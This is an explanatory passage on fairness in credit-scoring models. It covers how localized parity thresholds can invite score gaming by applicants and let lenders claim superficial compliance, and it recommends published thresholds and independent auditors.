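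The jumps also give people a reason to game the score. A member of B who raises a base prediction from 47 to 49 gains about 13 points and passes, so a small change in reported income could decide the outcome. Under full alignment, the same increase would raise the score from 60.6 to 64.2. Charpentier and colleagues warn that changes near a cutoff may create unexpected incentives.

Whoever chooses the thresholds can choose ones at which the groups already match. In the running example, 2.3% of each group have a base prediction below 30. A lender could report parity at 30 and claim complete success without changing any predictions, even though the KS gap would still be 0.54. Charpentier and colleagues call the choice of thresholds normative and note that a poor choice may hide disparities elsewhere or allow superficial compliance. They recommend publishing the chosen thresholds, testing alternatives,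 and checking errors and subgroups.

Even full parity allows disparities among subgroups, which *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* describes as a sensitivity to gerrymandering. Localized parity adds another risk, because someone must choose which region to align. The historical approval rate is a natural guide, but it already reflects the problem if the lender approved too few people from one group in the past. An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing the thresholds independently of the developer and by looking at the full distributions before accepting parity at a few points.
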